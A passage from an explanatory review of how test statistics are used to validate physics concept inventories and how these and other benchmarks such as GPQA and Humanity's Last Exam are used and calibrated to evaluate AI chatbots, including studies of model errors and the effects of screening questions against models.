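| Three-parameter | 90% | 21% | 90 | 900 |

Adams and Wieman cite a similar textbook range, from 200 students for the Rasch model to 1,000 for the most demanding models. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of 2,802 students at Ohio State University, more than either rule requires. They wanted a model that allows for guessing and for strong students who run out of hard items.

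The Rasch model needs the least data, and its advocates also have a theoretical reason to prefer it. For two students, A and B, the difference between their log-odds of success on any item is (θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b). The difficulty cancels and leaves θ_A − θ_B, so the comparison is the same whichever items they answer. In the two-parameter model the difference is a(θ_A − θ_B), which varies by item. Meyer and colleagues treat the cancellation as a requirement for proper measurement. When answers do not fit the Rasch model, they revise the test, whereas most users of item response theory would choose a model that fits better.

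They check the fit with two statistics, infit and outfit, which compare the actual scatter of answers around the predicted chances with the scatter that the model predicts. A value of 1 means the two match, and 1.2 means 20% more scatter than predicted. Infit gives more weight to students whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. Meyer and colleagues accepted values from 0.7 to 1.3. All 20 items fell within that range, though one barely did, with an outfit of 1.29. They kept that item and plan to monitor it. They also report Ding's criticism that physics education studies apply inconsistent limits, sometimes within a single study.

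Item response theory also shows at which ability levels a test is most precise. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over all items, where P is the student's probability of answering an item correctly. For 20 items whose difficulty matches the student's ability, each P is 0.5, the sum is 5 and the error is 0.45 logits. If all 20 items are three logits below the student's ability, the error is 1.05 logits.

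Item response theory often adds little to classical statistics for judging individual items. The study of algorithm selection had enough students for item response theory but kept the classical statistics so that versions of its test could be compared. It also states that classical measures of difficulty and discrimination work as well on most real data. Virzi, Bozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison between Rasch analysis and Classical Test Theory for a Physics questionnaire*, applied both methods to a small sample of future engineering students and found good agreement. Adams and Wieman see item response theory as useful mainly for building equivalent forms of a test, or a test that is most precise at a chosen level of ability, and neither is a goal for a concept inventory. They also doubt that it suits inventories, because its models assume a single underlying ability.

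### Factor analysis and the dispute over the Force Concept Inventory

Factor analysis can check that assumption. It looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between pairs of items. An item's loading is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor explains everything that two items have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. If they correlate at 0.60 instead, they probably share something else, such as a topic or a diagram.

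In an exploratory analysis, software derives the factors from the responses, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure that the researchers chose in advance. Meyer and colleagues ran a confirmatory analysis with one factor. The loadings ranged from 0.38 to 0.76, above the customary minimum of 0.3, and the fit met the usual standards. They concluded that a single total score fairly summarized their test. Adams and Wieman advise having at least ten times as many responses as questions for either kind of analysis.

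The best-known dispute over factor analysis in this field concerns the Force Concept Inventory, which divides the concept of force into six parts and assigns items to each. A teacher might therefore treat the items in one part as a small test of that part. Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*, ran a factor analysis on students' answers and found that the items did not group into these parts. According to *Model Analysis*, the only distinct cluster was the items on Newton's third law, which states that two bodies always push on each other with equal force.

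Hestenes and Halloun replied in the same journal that year, and Adams and Wieman recount that the inventory's makers withdrew their suggestion to look at groups of items. But the makers kept the six parts as their account of the concept of force. Halloun and Hestenes write in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data* that Huffman and Heller accepted both that account and the inventory's validity as a test of the Newtonian concept. Heller and Huffman continued to urge caution in interpreting the scores.

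Much of the dispute is about whether the six parts describe Newtonian theory or how students think. They can be a correct division of the theory even if no student thinks in those terms. If they also describe students, someone who understands one item in a part should usually understand the others, and Huffman and Heller found little sign of that in their data. Students with fragmented ideas answer inconsistently, so their answers may show few clear factors however good the test is. Factor analysis alone therefore cannot distinguish a badly designed test from students whose ideas are not yet coherent.

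Sample size matters too. Scott, Schumayer and Gray (2012), in *Exploratory factor analysis of a Force Concept Inventory data set*, had 2,109 respondents, far more than the 300 that Adams and Wieman's rule requires for a 30-item inventory. Several studies with larger samples than Huffman and Heller's have found factors that make sense to a physicist. But *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018) pointed out that nobody had tested any of these structures on data other than those that had produced them. It set out to test the original division, the one by Scott and colleagues, and a new one. Analysts have found as many as five factors, and the way the items group varies with the sample and the method. Except possibly for Newton's third law, there are therefore no settled parts of the force concept on which to compare two test-takers.

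### Validating the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory

*A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics* (Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues, 2026) shows how the statistics work together in validating a test of how motion looks to different observers. The test covers reference frames (the viewpoints from which observers measure motion), the principle that the laws of mechanics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and the equivalence principle, which explains why people in free fall feel weightless. An earlier version, presented in *An inventory on the principle of relativity and the principle of equivalence* (Salmoiraghi, Marzari and colleagues, 2025), had 22 items and was given to 200 students.

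The final version has 21 items. Its makers interviewed students, consulted experts and ran pilot studies, and over several years they gave the test to 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)*, a page in PhysPort's online library of physics tests, reports an average score of 12.9 out of 21 (standard deviation 4.0), an average difficulty index of 0.61, a KR-20 of 0.78 and a Ferguson's delta of 0.97.

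*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of students who answered each item correctly. The shares range from 87% down to 21% for the hardest item, which concerns a liquid on a frictionless slope. Students did well on an item about combining velocities (84%) and badly on one about a pendulum in free fall (31%). The researchers later gave the same test to chatbots.

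These shares are enough to check the reliability figure by hand. The values of p(1 − p) for the 21 items add up to 4.07, and the variance of the totals is 4.0 squared, or 16. KR-20 is 21/20 × (1 − 4.07/16), which gives 0.78, as PhysPort reports. The standard error of measurement is 4.0 × √0.22, or about 1.9 items. The standard error of the difference between two students' scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.7 items, so their scores must differ by more than five items for a tester to be 95% confident which student has the higher true score.

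The delta of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because even a test with a reliability of zero could come right up to the usual threshold. If the 21 items had the same difficulties but were uncorrelated, the totals would still have a standard deviation of about 2.0, and delta would be about 0.90. Meyer and colleagues report a delta of 0.98 for their own test and warn that it mainly describes the group of students.

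PhysPort also notes that the test has too few hard items to separate the best students from one another. The Rasch model gives a rough estimate of the effect if the listed shares are treated as an average student's chances of getting each item right. The average student would then get 12.9 items right and a student one logit above average 16.5, a difference of 3.6. Students two and three logits above average would get 18.9 and 20.1, a difference of only 1.2 for the same gap in ability. That is smaller than the two-item margin of error, and a tester with two strong chatbots would have to compare them at this level of ability.

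All of these figures are calculated from answers to the test itself, so a test that consistently measures the wrong thing could produce them too. Adams and Wieman therefore recommend comparing scores with outside measures, such as exams, homework and other tests. A physics test, for example, should correlate more closely with a test of logical reasoning than with one of writing ability. Meyer and colleagues had no established test of quantum computing to compare theirs with, so they compared graduate students with undergraduates. The graduate students scored higher, as expected, averaging 0.49 logits against −0.21 for the undergraduates, although a test of general mathematical skill might show the same gap.

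### How strict the thresholds should be

*Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (2026), a study of high school physics, lists the values researchers in the field commonly want: a difficulty index between 0.30 and 0.90, and minimums of 0.30 for the discrimination index, 0.20 for the point-biserial coefficient (the correlation between an item and the total score), 0.70 for reliability and 0.90 for Ferguson's delta. Meyer and colleagues add that a reliability of 0.70 is enough for measuring groups, but measuring individuals requires 0.80.

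Researchers sometimes apply such lists mechanically. The high school study calls its reliability values reasonable, although one of them is 1.16. If the index is alpha or KR-20, as the threshold of 0.70 suggests, that value must be a mistake, because neither can exceed 1.

Sources also differ on the acceptable range of difficulty, which affects which items are kept. With a range of 0.3 to 0.9, only one item in the relativity inventory is out of range, the one about liquid on a frictionless slope, which is too hard. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, that item is acceptable but five others are too easy.

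Adams and Wieman object to the whole approach, arguing that the thresholds come from tests meant to rank individuals on a single ability and that an inventory that gives feedback on teaching can properly fall below them. If nearly all students get an item wrong before a course and nearly all get it right afterward, its discrimination index is close to zero both times, because strong and weak students answer alike. Yet it is one of the best items for showing that the teaching worked. An item on a vital concept that no student has learned also discriminates poorly, but it may persuade a teacher to change the course. A low item-rest correlation can mean that students learn one concept separately from the others, which is useful for a teacher to know.

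They say much the same about alpha. Teachers want a short test that covers several concepts, and both shortness and breadth lower alpha without making the test worse for its purpose. Two inventories partly support this. *Inventory of Galilean Transformation of uniform linear motion in position-time graphs* describes 15 items on one narrow skill with an omega of 0.88, while the 21 items of the relativity inventory cover three topics and have a KR-20 of 0.78. But the two tests were given to different students, so breadth may not be the only reason for the difference.

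A high alpha can also be a sign of redundancy. If a 10-item test has an alpha of 0.60, and every item is printed twice and students give the same answers both times, alpha rises to 0.81, although the second copy adds no information about the students. Deleting the items with the lowest correlations to raise alpha may have a similar but less obvious effect, because it can narrow the test to concepts whose items happen to correlate with each other.

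The argument is sound for the use that Adams and Wieman have in mind. An error of 1.9 items per student shrinks to about 0.15 items in the average of a class of 150, so a teacher can trust the class result even though any single score is uncertain. Someone comparing the knowledge of two test-takers has no class to average over, so the stricter standard for individuals applies. Even a good alpha from the students may not carry over to other test-takers, because alpha depends on how widely the students' scores spread. Among test-takers who all score near the top, the same 21 items could have a much lower reliability.

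## The case for giving chatbots tests validated on students

Concept inventories exist for most topics of an undergraduate physics course, and physics education researchers have been giving them to chatbots since early 2023. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, gave the main reasons for starting with the Force Concept Inventory. It tests concepts rather than calculation or memorized facts, researchers have studied and validated it thoroughly, and so many students have taken it that their scores provide natural benchmarks for a chatbot's. Using an existing test also saves the half year of work that Adams and Wieman estimate for a new one. Kortemeyer and colleagues add that inventories are more standardized than the exams of any single course.

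The distractors are part of the attraction, because a wrong answer should reveal what kind of mistake the test-taker made.

These researchers mostly want to advise teachers on how far to trust a chatbot that students use for homework or that a school uses for tutoring and grading. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, cite evidence that a model grades and gives feedback on physics problems better when it can solve them itself. Testing a model on the diagrams and questions that students meet therefore makes sense for advising teachers. The test must meet a higher standard if the same scores are used to decide which of two models knows more physics.

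### Early results on the Force Concept Inventory

The first version of ChatGPT could read only text, and 18 of the inventory's 30 items refer to a figure. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) reports the results of giving ChatGPT the test once, with the figures described in words as they would be for a blind student. It scored 18 out of 30, or 60%, the suggested threshold for a beginner who has just grasped Newtonian ideas. Kortemeyer suspected that the model had trained on the test, so he changed the story and the order of the options in the last item, but this did not affect the answer.

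West also described the figures in words but dropped seven items, including the only ones on motion in a straight line. On the other 23, ChatGPT 3.5 did at least as well by some measures as the median student after one semester, and ChatGPT 4 did nearly as well as an expert. West claimed only that the chatbot could "project" an understanding of physics, meaning that it behaved as if it understood, and left open whether it did.

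Putting a figure into words can subtly change a test item. One item shows a ball swinging in a circle on a string and asks which of several drawn paths it will follow when the string breaks. West described the paths using compass directions, because calling one "tangential to the circle" might have changed the difficulty a great deal. Kortemeyer and colleagues later gave GPT-4o the original item as a screenshot in 32 languages. The model often explained the physics reasonably, but in 96 answers it picked the right option once and the same wrong option 88 times. Both versions test the same physics, but the screenshot also requires the model to match a path in a drawing to its letter.

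Kortemeyer saw a beginner's misconceptions in several of ChatGPT's wrong answers. It chose options in which a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, whatever its earlier motion, and options in which the more active of two objects exerts the greater force. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, also found many student misconceptions in ChatGPT's answers to standard physics and chemistry questions. If such matches were typical, teachers could use a chatbot's wrong choices to diagnose its misconceptions much as they do with a student's. But Kortemeyer had only one answer per item, and later work with repeated runs found a different pattern.

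### GPT-4o on 54 inventories

The broadest study of this kind, by Kortemeyer and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. They used only PhysPort inventories with evidence in at least three of the site's seven validation categories, such as student interviews, expert review and statistical analysis. The 54 inventories and their translations came to 3,662 images.

In English, the model averaged 71.1%. Its scores on individual inventories ranged from 27% on a geometrical optics test to 97% on a density survey and a thermodynamics survey. By subject, it did best in thermodynamics (85.2%) and worst in laboratory skills (35.0%).

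Scores also varied widely by language. On the Force Concept Inventory, the model scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish but 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, where random guessing among five options would give 20%. The researchers could not judge the quality of most translations and suspected the model might misread non-Latin scripts in screenshots, so the low scores are weak evidence about its knowledge of physics. Items that were hard in English tended to be hard in other languages as well. When all three English answers to an item were correct, 82% of the answers in other languages were also correct, compared with 18% when all three were wrong.

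Pictures lowered the model's score substantially only when it had to read them. The model correctly answered 81% of text-only items, 79% of items whose picture only repeated information in the text, and 49% of items that needed the picture.

In 68.9% of the comparisons, GPT-4o scored above the average for undergraduates who had finished a course. This percentage counts each language version of a test separately, so the Force Concept Inventory alone is counted 32 times, although most of the student scores came from English speakers. A student average is a useful reference only if the reader knows which students produced it, because the averages, which were collected from published papers, vary widely. On the Mechanics Baseline Test, for example, they are 35%, 48%, 66% and 73%, and GPT-4o's 44% in English beat only the lowest.

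### Several models on the same items

After studying a single model, Polverini and Gregorcic compared 14 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. They used 102 items from four inventories on electricity and magnetism, motion graphs, quantum mechanics and geometrical optics, with ten runs per item. All but two of the items require interpreting an image. They prompted the models for little more than an answer in a fixed format, and let them answer N if no option seemed correct, to discourage guessing.

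Scores ranged from 21.0% for the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3-4b, to 76.2% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o scored 42.8%. Price was a poor predictor of performance. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.0% and cost $4.54 for one pass through the items, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8% for about $0.10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.8% with reasoning and 62.5% without.

The top two models were o3 at 76.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.8%. They tied on electricity and magnetism at 87.4%, o3 scored higher on motion graphs (88.5% to 84.2%) and quantum mechanics (74.0% to 72.0%), and Gemini scored higher on optics (51.5% to 45.5%). The optics test contributed 20 items and the motion graphs test 26, so a few more optics items could have reversed the overall order. Polverini and Gregorcic treated the four inventories as a single benchmark and did not set out to weigh the subjects against each other.

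The researchers scored only the answer letters, and they note that a model may have chosen a correct option for incorrect reasons. They also used only the first of four parts of each optics item, leaving out the parts that ask for an explanation and the test-taker's confidence. By Adams and Wieman's standard, this is an altered test, and so is any inventory with an extra N option. The best models scored above published student averages on all four inventories, but those students had answered under different rules.

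Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) used the same approach outside physics in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. They gave six chatbots five published tests that describe an emotional situation and ask what a person probably feels or should do. Each chatbot took each test ten times. The chatbots averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Those people were mostly students and online workers, so the 56% is not a figure for people in general.

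### An inventory that was not yet public

Most of these tests had circulated for years, so a model's training data may have included the items or their answers. Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem with the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, the 21-item test of how motion looks to different observers. Three of them had helped develop it. They collected their data between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, before the test's developers had published the items or the answer key.

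They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter and faster Gemini 3 Flash. Each model received each item 30 times as a screenshot of an English translation, which gave 630 responses per model and 1,890 in all. The prompt asked for a description of the picture, a step-by-step derivation of the physics, and the letter of the answer.

This structure let the researchers look for the source of an error. They coded every response, including the correct ones, on three yes-or-no questions:

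- Visual: does the response describe the picture correctly?
- Reasoning: does it apply the right physics, even if it has misread the picture?
- Coordination: does the chosen letter follow from what the response has just argued?

Two researchers independently coded the same 180 responses, most of them to items they expected to be hard to code, and agreed on 538 of 540 decisions. One person then coded the remaining responses. The codes describe the written text, and Tufino and colleagues do not claim that the codes reveal what happens inside a model.

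Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, against 62% for the 267 students at Trento. Flash answered 17 of the 21 items correctly in every run, Pro 16 and GPT-5.2 ten, but the models almost always got some of the remaining items wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the items with the largest differences. GPT-5.2 has three columns because the researchers later repeated its test with reasoning on.

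| Item | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, medium | GPT-5.2, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (drone and boat) | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 (liquid, frictionless slope) | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 | 90 |
| 16 (liquid, slope with friction) | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 (a diagram that models misread) | 53 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 63 | 50 |
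| 21 (orbital motion) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 97 | 93 |
| All 21 items | 62 | 97 | 89 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

### What the coding revealed

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 missed the drone item in all 30 runs. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes in a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. The question is whether the drone's speed is greater, equal or smaller for Alice than for Roberto, or impossible to determine without knowing the speeds. The drone flies at a right angle to the boat's motion, so its speed is always greater for Alice. If the drone flies at 4 meters per second and the boat moves at 3, Alice sees it move at √(4² + 3²), or 5 meters per second.

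GPT-5.2 always answered that the speeds were needed. It misread the drone's path, which looks diagonal because of the drawing's perspective, as running partly along the river. Its answer would be correct for such a path, so the researchers coded all 30 responses as visual errors with sound physics. Scoring only the chosen letter would have suggested that the model could not combine velocities.

Right answers could be just as misleading. On the item about a liquid on a frictionless slope, Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses and Pro in 25, yet both chose the correct answer every time because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. GPT-5.2 got the version with friction right once, and only because it both misread the picture and argued that the water surface would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible. The Force Concept Inventory's developers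 found the same kind of false positive when they interviewed students.

Coordination errors were rare. In one, GPT-5.2 explained that an apple seen from an accelerating train falls in a straight line, and then chose a parabola because the apple is a projectile.

Tufino and colleagues conclude that the failures came mainly from misread pictures rather than gaps in physics. This is clearly true of Flash, whose wrong answers were all visual errors. It holds less well for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Items 4, 15, 16 and 20, where visual errors dominated, account for 114 of its 168 wrong answers, but it got the physics wrong on the items about orbital motion and the falling pendulum. Turning reasoning on also raised its score on item 15 from 7% to 90%, so more reasoning sometimes makes up for an apparent visual error.

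One failure was due to a translation. The first item asks about the acceleration of a body in a reference frame fixed to that body (*solidale al corpo* in the Italian original). The English version used "comoving", and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in one run out of 30. It often took the word to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, and in such a frame the body can still accelerate. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2's score rose to 80%. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either word.

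The main results use the reworded item, and the paper discloses that the wording was changed afterward. With the original word, GPT-5.2's average would have been about 70% instead of 73%. Students had taken the test in Italian, so none of them saw the problematic word.

The distractors were a weak guide to the models' errors. GPT-5.2 gave at least one wrong answer on 11 items, but its most frequent wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them, all of which it usually got right. On the items it usually got wrong, it favored options that students chose less often. This is evidence against using distractors to diagnose models the way they are used to diagnose students. The written descriptions and derivations were more informative, but reading them takes much longer than scoring multiple-choice answers.

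The models' answers also varied less than the students'. When a model got an item wrong, it tended to repeat the same wrong option, while students spread their errors across several. Part of this difference comes from the study design, since 30 runs of one model are bound to vary less than 267 people who each answer once.

### The reasoning setting and the withdrawn model

Tufino and colleagues wanted a temperature of 0.7 for every model, to match earlier studies. OpenAI's API does not accept a temperature when reasoning is set to medium or high, so GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off. Google's API allows both, so the two Gemini models ran at their default reasoning setting, which is high. The original comparison was therefore between one model without reasoning and two with it.

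With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 averaged 85% at the medium setting and 86% at the high setting. Its gap with Gemini 3 Pro shrank from about 15 points to less than three, so most of the apparent difference came from the reasoning setting. Tufino and colleagues therefore treat the averages as descriptive and do not rank the models' knowledge of physics. Their study does not settle whether a fair comparison should give every model the same settings or each model its best ones.

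More reasoning did not always help. On item 20, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 19 times out of 30 at the medium setting and 15 times at the high setting. Tufino and colleagues interpret such drops as overthinking, but a difference of four answers in 30 could easily be due to chance.

The two Gemini models ran with the same settings. Flash, the lighter model, did at least as well as Pro on every item and led by 8.4 points overall. About three quarters of that lead comes from only two items, the drone item and item 20, on which Pro misread the diagrams. The lead therefore reflects how the models read those diagrams more than what they know about relative motion.

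Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for these models, so the researchers repeated the test at that value. By then they could no longer use Gemini 3 Pro, because Google had released the preview version on 18 November 2025 and withdrawn it on 9 March 2026, before the study appeared in print. They used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a medium reasoning setting. The repeat accepted only one of the two correct answers to item 21. Without that item, the gap between Flash and the Pro model fell from 8.8 points to 3.0.

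Tufino and colleagues present this as a check on temperature, which it is for Flash. For Pro, they changed the model, the temperature and the reasoning setting together, so any of these could explain the smaller gap. Gemini 3 Pro answered item 20 correctly in 13% of runs, while its successor did so in all of them. Nobody can now rerun the original model to find out why, but the researchers published the raw responses, so others can at least check the coding.

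### What the holders concede

Kortemeyer and colleagues accept that inventories are meant to evaluate teaching, often through the learning gain, which is the rise in a class's score from before the course to after it. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) recounts that inventories helped to show that interactive teaching produces larger gains, and that few students fully understand Newtonian force even after traditional instruction. Kortemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from this practice by judging one model on its absolute score.

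The departure matters because a chatbot does not take the course, so it has no gain to measure. Kortemeyer gave his students the Force Concept Inventory at the start and end of the semester but gave it to ChatGPT only once. There is also no class whose scores can be averaged to reduce the effect of luck. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in a single reply, but they do not make up for an item that one of the models misreads every time.

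Beating the average student on such a test is also a modest achievement. Test makers aim for items of medium difficulty, so student averages tend to be around 50%, and Kortemeyer and colleagues point out that beating the average student roughly means scoring above that. In almost every case some students still outscored GPT-4o, and so did graduate students wherever the researchers had figures for them. PhysPort notes that the relativity inventory is short of hard items, so a score of 97% leaves almost no room to tell whether one model knows more than another.

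Tufino and colleagues call their comparison with students exploratory. The students came from one university and took the test on paper in Italian. The researchers argue that students' wrong answers reflect difficulty with a concept, while models' wrong answers mostly reflect a misread picture or word.

The scores can still be useful to a teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot will get a homework diagram wrong. For judging the models themselves, Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that it may be worth developing assessments specifically for the AI systems that schools will use, though they do not yet know what these would look like.

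## The case for writing and calibrating tests for models

Kortemeyer and colleagues raise the possibility of assessments made specifically for AI, and Sühr and colleagues call for them in a position paper whose title begins *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They compare current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. They say testers make an ontological error when they treat a language model's score on a test calibrated on people as a measurement of the same trait, without checking that the trait and the test carry over to models.

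A test written for people may not work for language models because its makers estimated each item's difficulty, and how closely it tracks the trait, from the answers of a group that doesn't include models. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. The trait itself may also fail to carry over to models, which they call construct mismatch. Theories of human personality summarize how people differ in thinking, feeling and behavior, and human bodies and social lives shape those differences. Models may differ from one another in quite different ways.

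Construct mismatch is a stronger objection to a personality test than to a biology test. A model can be right or wrong about whether undirected motion can bring ADP to an enzyme, whatever kind of thing the model is, because the answer is a fact about cells. Population mismatch affects both tests equally. For example, Tufino and colleagues found that students and GPT-5.2 often chose different distractors.

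Sühr and colleagues want testers to establish measurement invariance before they compare groups. A test has this property if two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they come from. They argue that testers cannot assume it even between two language models, because developers train them on different data. Extra training in law, for example, would raise a model's MMLU score, but this would not show that its general intelligence had risen. Li (2026) reports in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that researchers compared descendants of Meta's Llama models with descendants of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even among models with equal total scores, the two families differed widely in their success on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks (fixed sets of test items that developers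 run on many models).

They also object that many studies had little chance of contradicting the claim they tested. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, the average person scores between about 2.9 and 3.7 on each trait. A model that always picks the same option also ends up near the middle, because the scoring reverses some of the items, so a "human-like" average is no evidence of a human-like personality. Correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence for a similar reason. A new intelligence test may correlate with older ones only because scores on all of them reflect how much computation went into training.

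AI researchers can check a knowledge test more directly than psychologists can, because they can control a model's training data. A researcher could train two copies of a model, withhold all texts on genetics from one, and see whether the two score differently on a genetics test.

Sühr and colleagues also present the opposing view, argued by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep leaderboards, but reply that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, and that ranking models on a dataset does not yet measure a trait. They offer no finished test of their own, and leave open which constructs suit AI and how to define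 a population of models that changes every few months. Other researchers have built tests for models in two ways, by having experts write very hard questions and by estimating the properties of items from models' answers.

### Expert questions: GPQA

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wanted questions that a web search would not answer. An expert wrote each question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could then revise it. A third expert and three people from other fields then tried to answer the revised version.

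The project cost about $120,000, and pay averaged almost $100 an hour. By the project's rough breakdown, each question took two hours of paid time: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 minutes for each of the two experts who checked it, and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. The outsiders actually spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

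The checking experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Experts make mistakes too, so the other 35% of the questions were not necessarily faulty. The makers read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert explicitly described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74%. For GPQA Diamond, the subset testers use most, the makers kept only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake.

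Some errors still got through. One physics question attributes Kraus operators, which describe a process acting on a quantum system, to a state of the system. The second expert to check the question pointed this out, but the makers had allowed only one round of revision, after the first expert's check. One of the formulas was also wrong. A solver could still find the correct answer by eliminating the options that broke certain mathematical conditions.

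The makers use the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling for interpreting scores. On the full collection, a model that rises from 50% to 70% has probably learned more science. Above 74%, further gains may come partly from predicting question writers' mistakes. They estimate that 74% to 100% of the Diamond set's questions have an objectively correct answer, and think the true figure is near the top of that range.

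GPQA thus mainly follows the expert half of Adams and Wieman's method. Experts wrote and checked the questions, but nobody based the distractors on a study of how language models, the intended test-takers, arrive at wrong answers.

### How fast a hard test fills up

Hard questions soon become easy for the best models. Scale Labs, the research arm of the company Scale AI, no longer considers MMLU and GPQA strong signals of progress, because leading models match or exceed human performance on them. Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed to it and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

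For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected any question that leading models of the time answered correctly, and human reviewers then examined the rest. The researchers later used models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, removed them, and replaced some with questions from a reserve pool.

In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with access to tools. Tools may account for part of this increase, which took less than two years.

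Both ends of this range are bad for comparing models. Near the top, strong models bunch together because few items are hard enough to separate them, which testers call a ceiling effect. Near the bottom, every model fails most items, so those items give no information. In the Rasch model, the information from an item is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. If all the items were equally hard, each would give 0.25 units at a score of 50%, 0.19 at 74%, 0.07 at 8%, and 0.03 at 97%, which Gemini 3 Flash scored on the relativity inventory. Humanity's Last Exam was therefore probably most useful for ranking the best models about midway through its life.

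Faulty keys also matter more as scores rise. If 10% of the keys are wrong, they could explain about a ninth of the misses for a model that scores 8% (and so misses 92% of the questions), but more than a third for a model that scores 74% (and so misses 26%). That is a good reason to refine a test once models do well on it. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, and models are already scoring well on it too. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in October 2026, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it.

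### What screening against models does to a comparison

Screening makes a test harder, but it also changes which items the test contains. For one thing, it concentrates faulty items, because a question with a wrong key looks exactly like one that no model can solve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys. If the screening models solve 70% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key, 285 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 15%, and human reviewers then have to find them.

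Screening can also lower the scores of the models that took part in it. Li proves that a model's score on the surviving questions would have been at least as high if an outside model had voted in its place, as long as testers score the same answers that served as votes. To see why, suppose a panel of four models includes model A, and a question is kept if fewer than two of them solve it. Model B is exactly as good as A but is not on the panel.

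- On 100 questions, none of the other three panel members is right. The rule keeps all of these whatever A answers. A and B each solve 20.
- On another 200 questions, exactly one of the other three is right, so A's vote decides. If A solves a question, the rule removes it. If A fails, the question stays. A solves 100, which leaves the 100 that it failed. B solves half of these, or 50.

The final test has 200 questions. A answers 20 correctly (10%) and B answers 70 (35%), even though they know the same amount. Real gaps are smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions, so B would miss many that A missed.

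The disadvantage can spread beyond the panel. Li used stored answers to BigCodeBench, a programming test, and found that the penalty also applied to panel members' answers in a different prompt format, even though those answers had not counted as votes. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line were at a modest disadvantage too. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had a similar panel, with descendants of Llama 2 casting half the votes in its screening. Model rankings changed more on the old MMLU questions that survived than on comparison sets matched for difficulty. Most of the changes involved models that scored near chance or came from the Llama 2 line. Li could not establish a reversal between the screening models and unrelated systems.

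Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four English-language datasets against different models and tested 18 models on the results. The filtered sets were harder for every model, but the models' ranking depended on which one was used as the filter. TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, has one part screened with a version of GPT-3 and one unscreened part. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that related GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unscreened part. Nobody can write new questions for the screened part by the same procedure, because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available.

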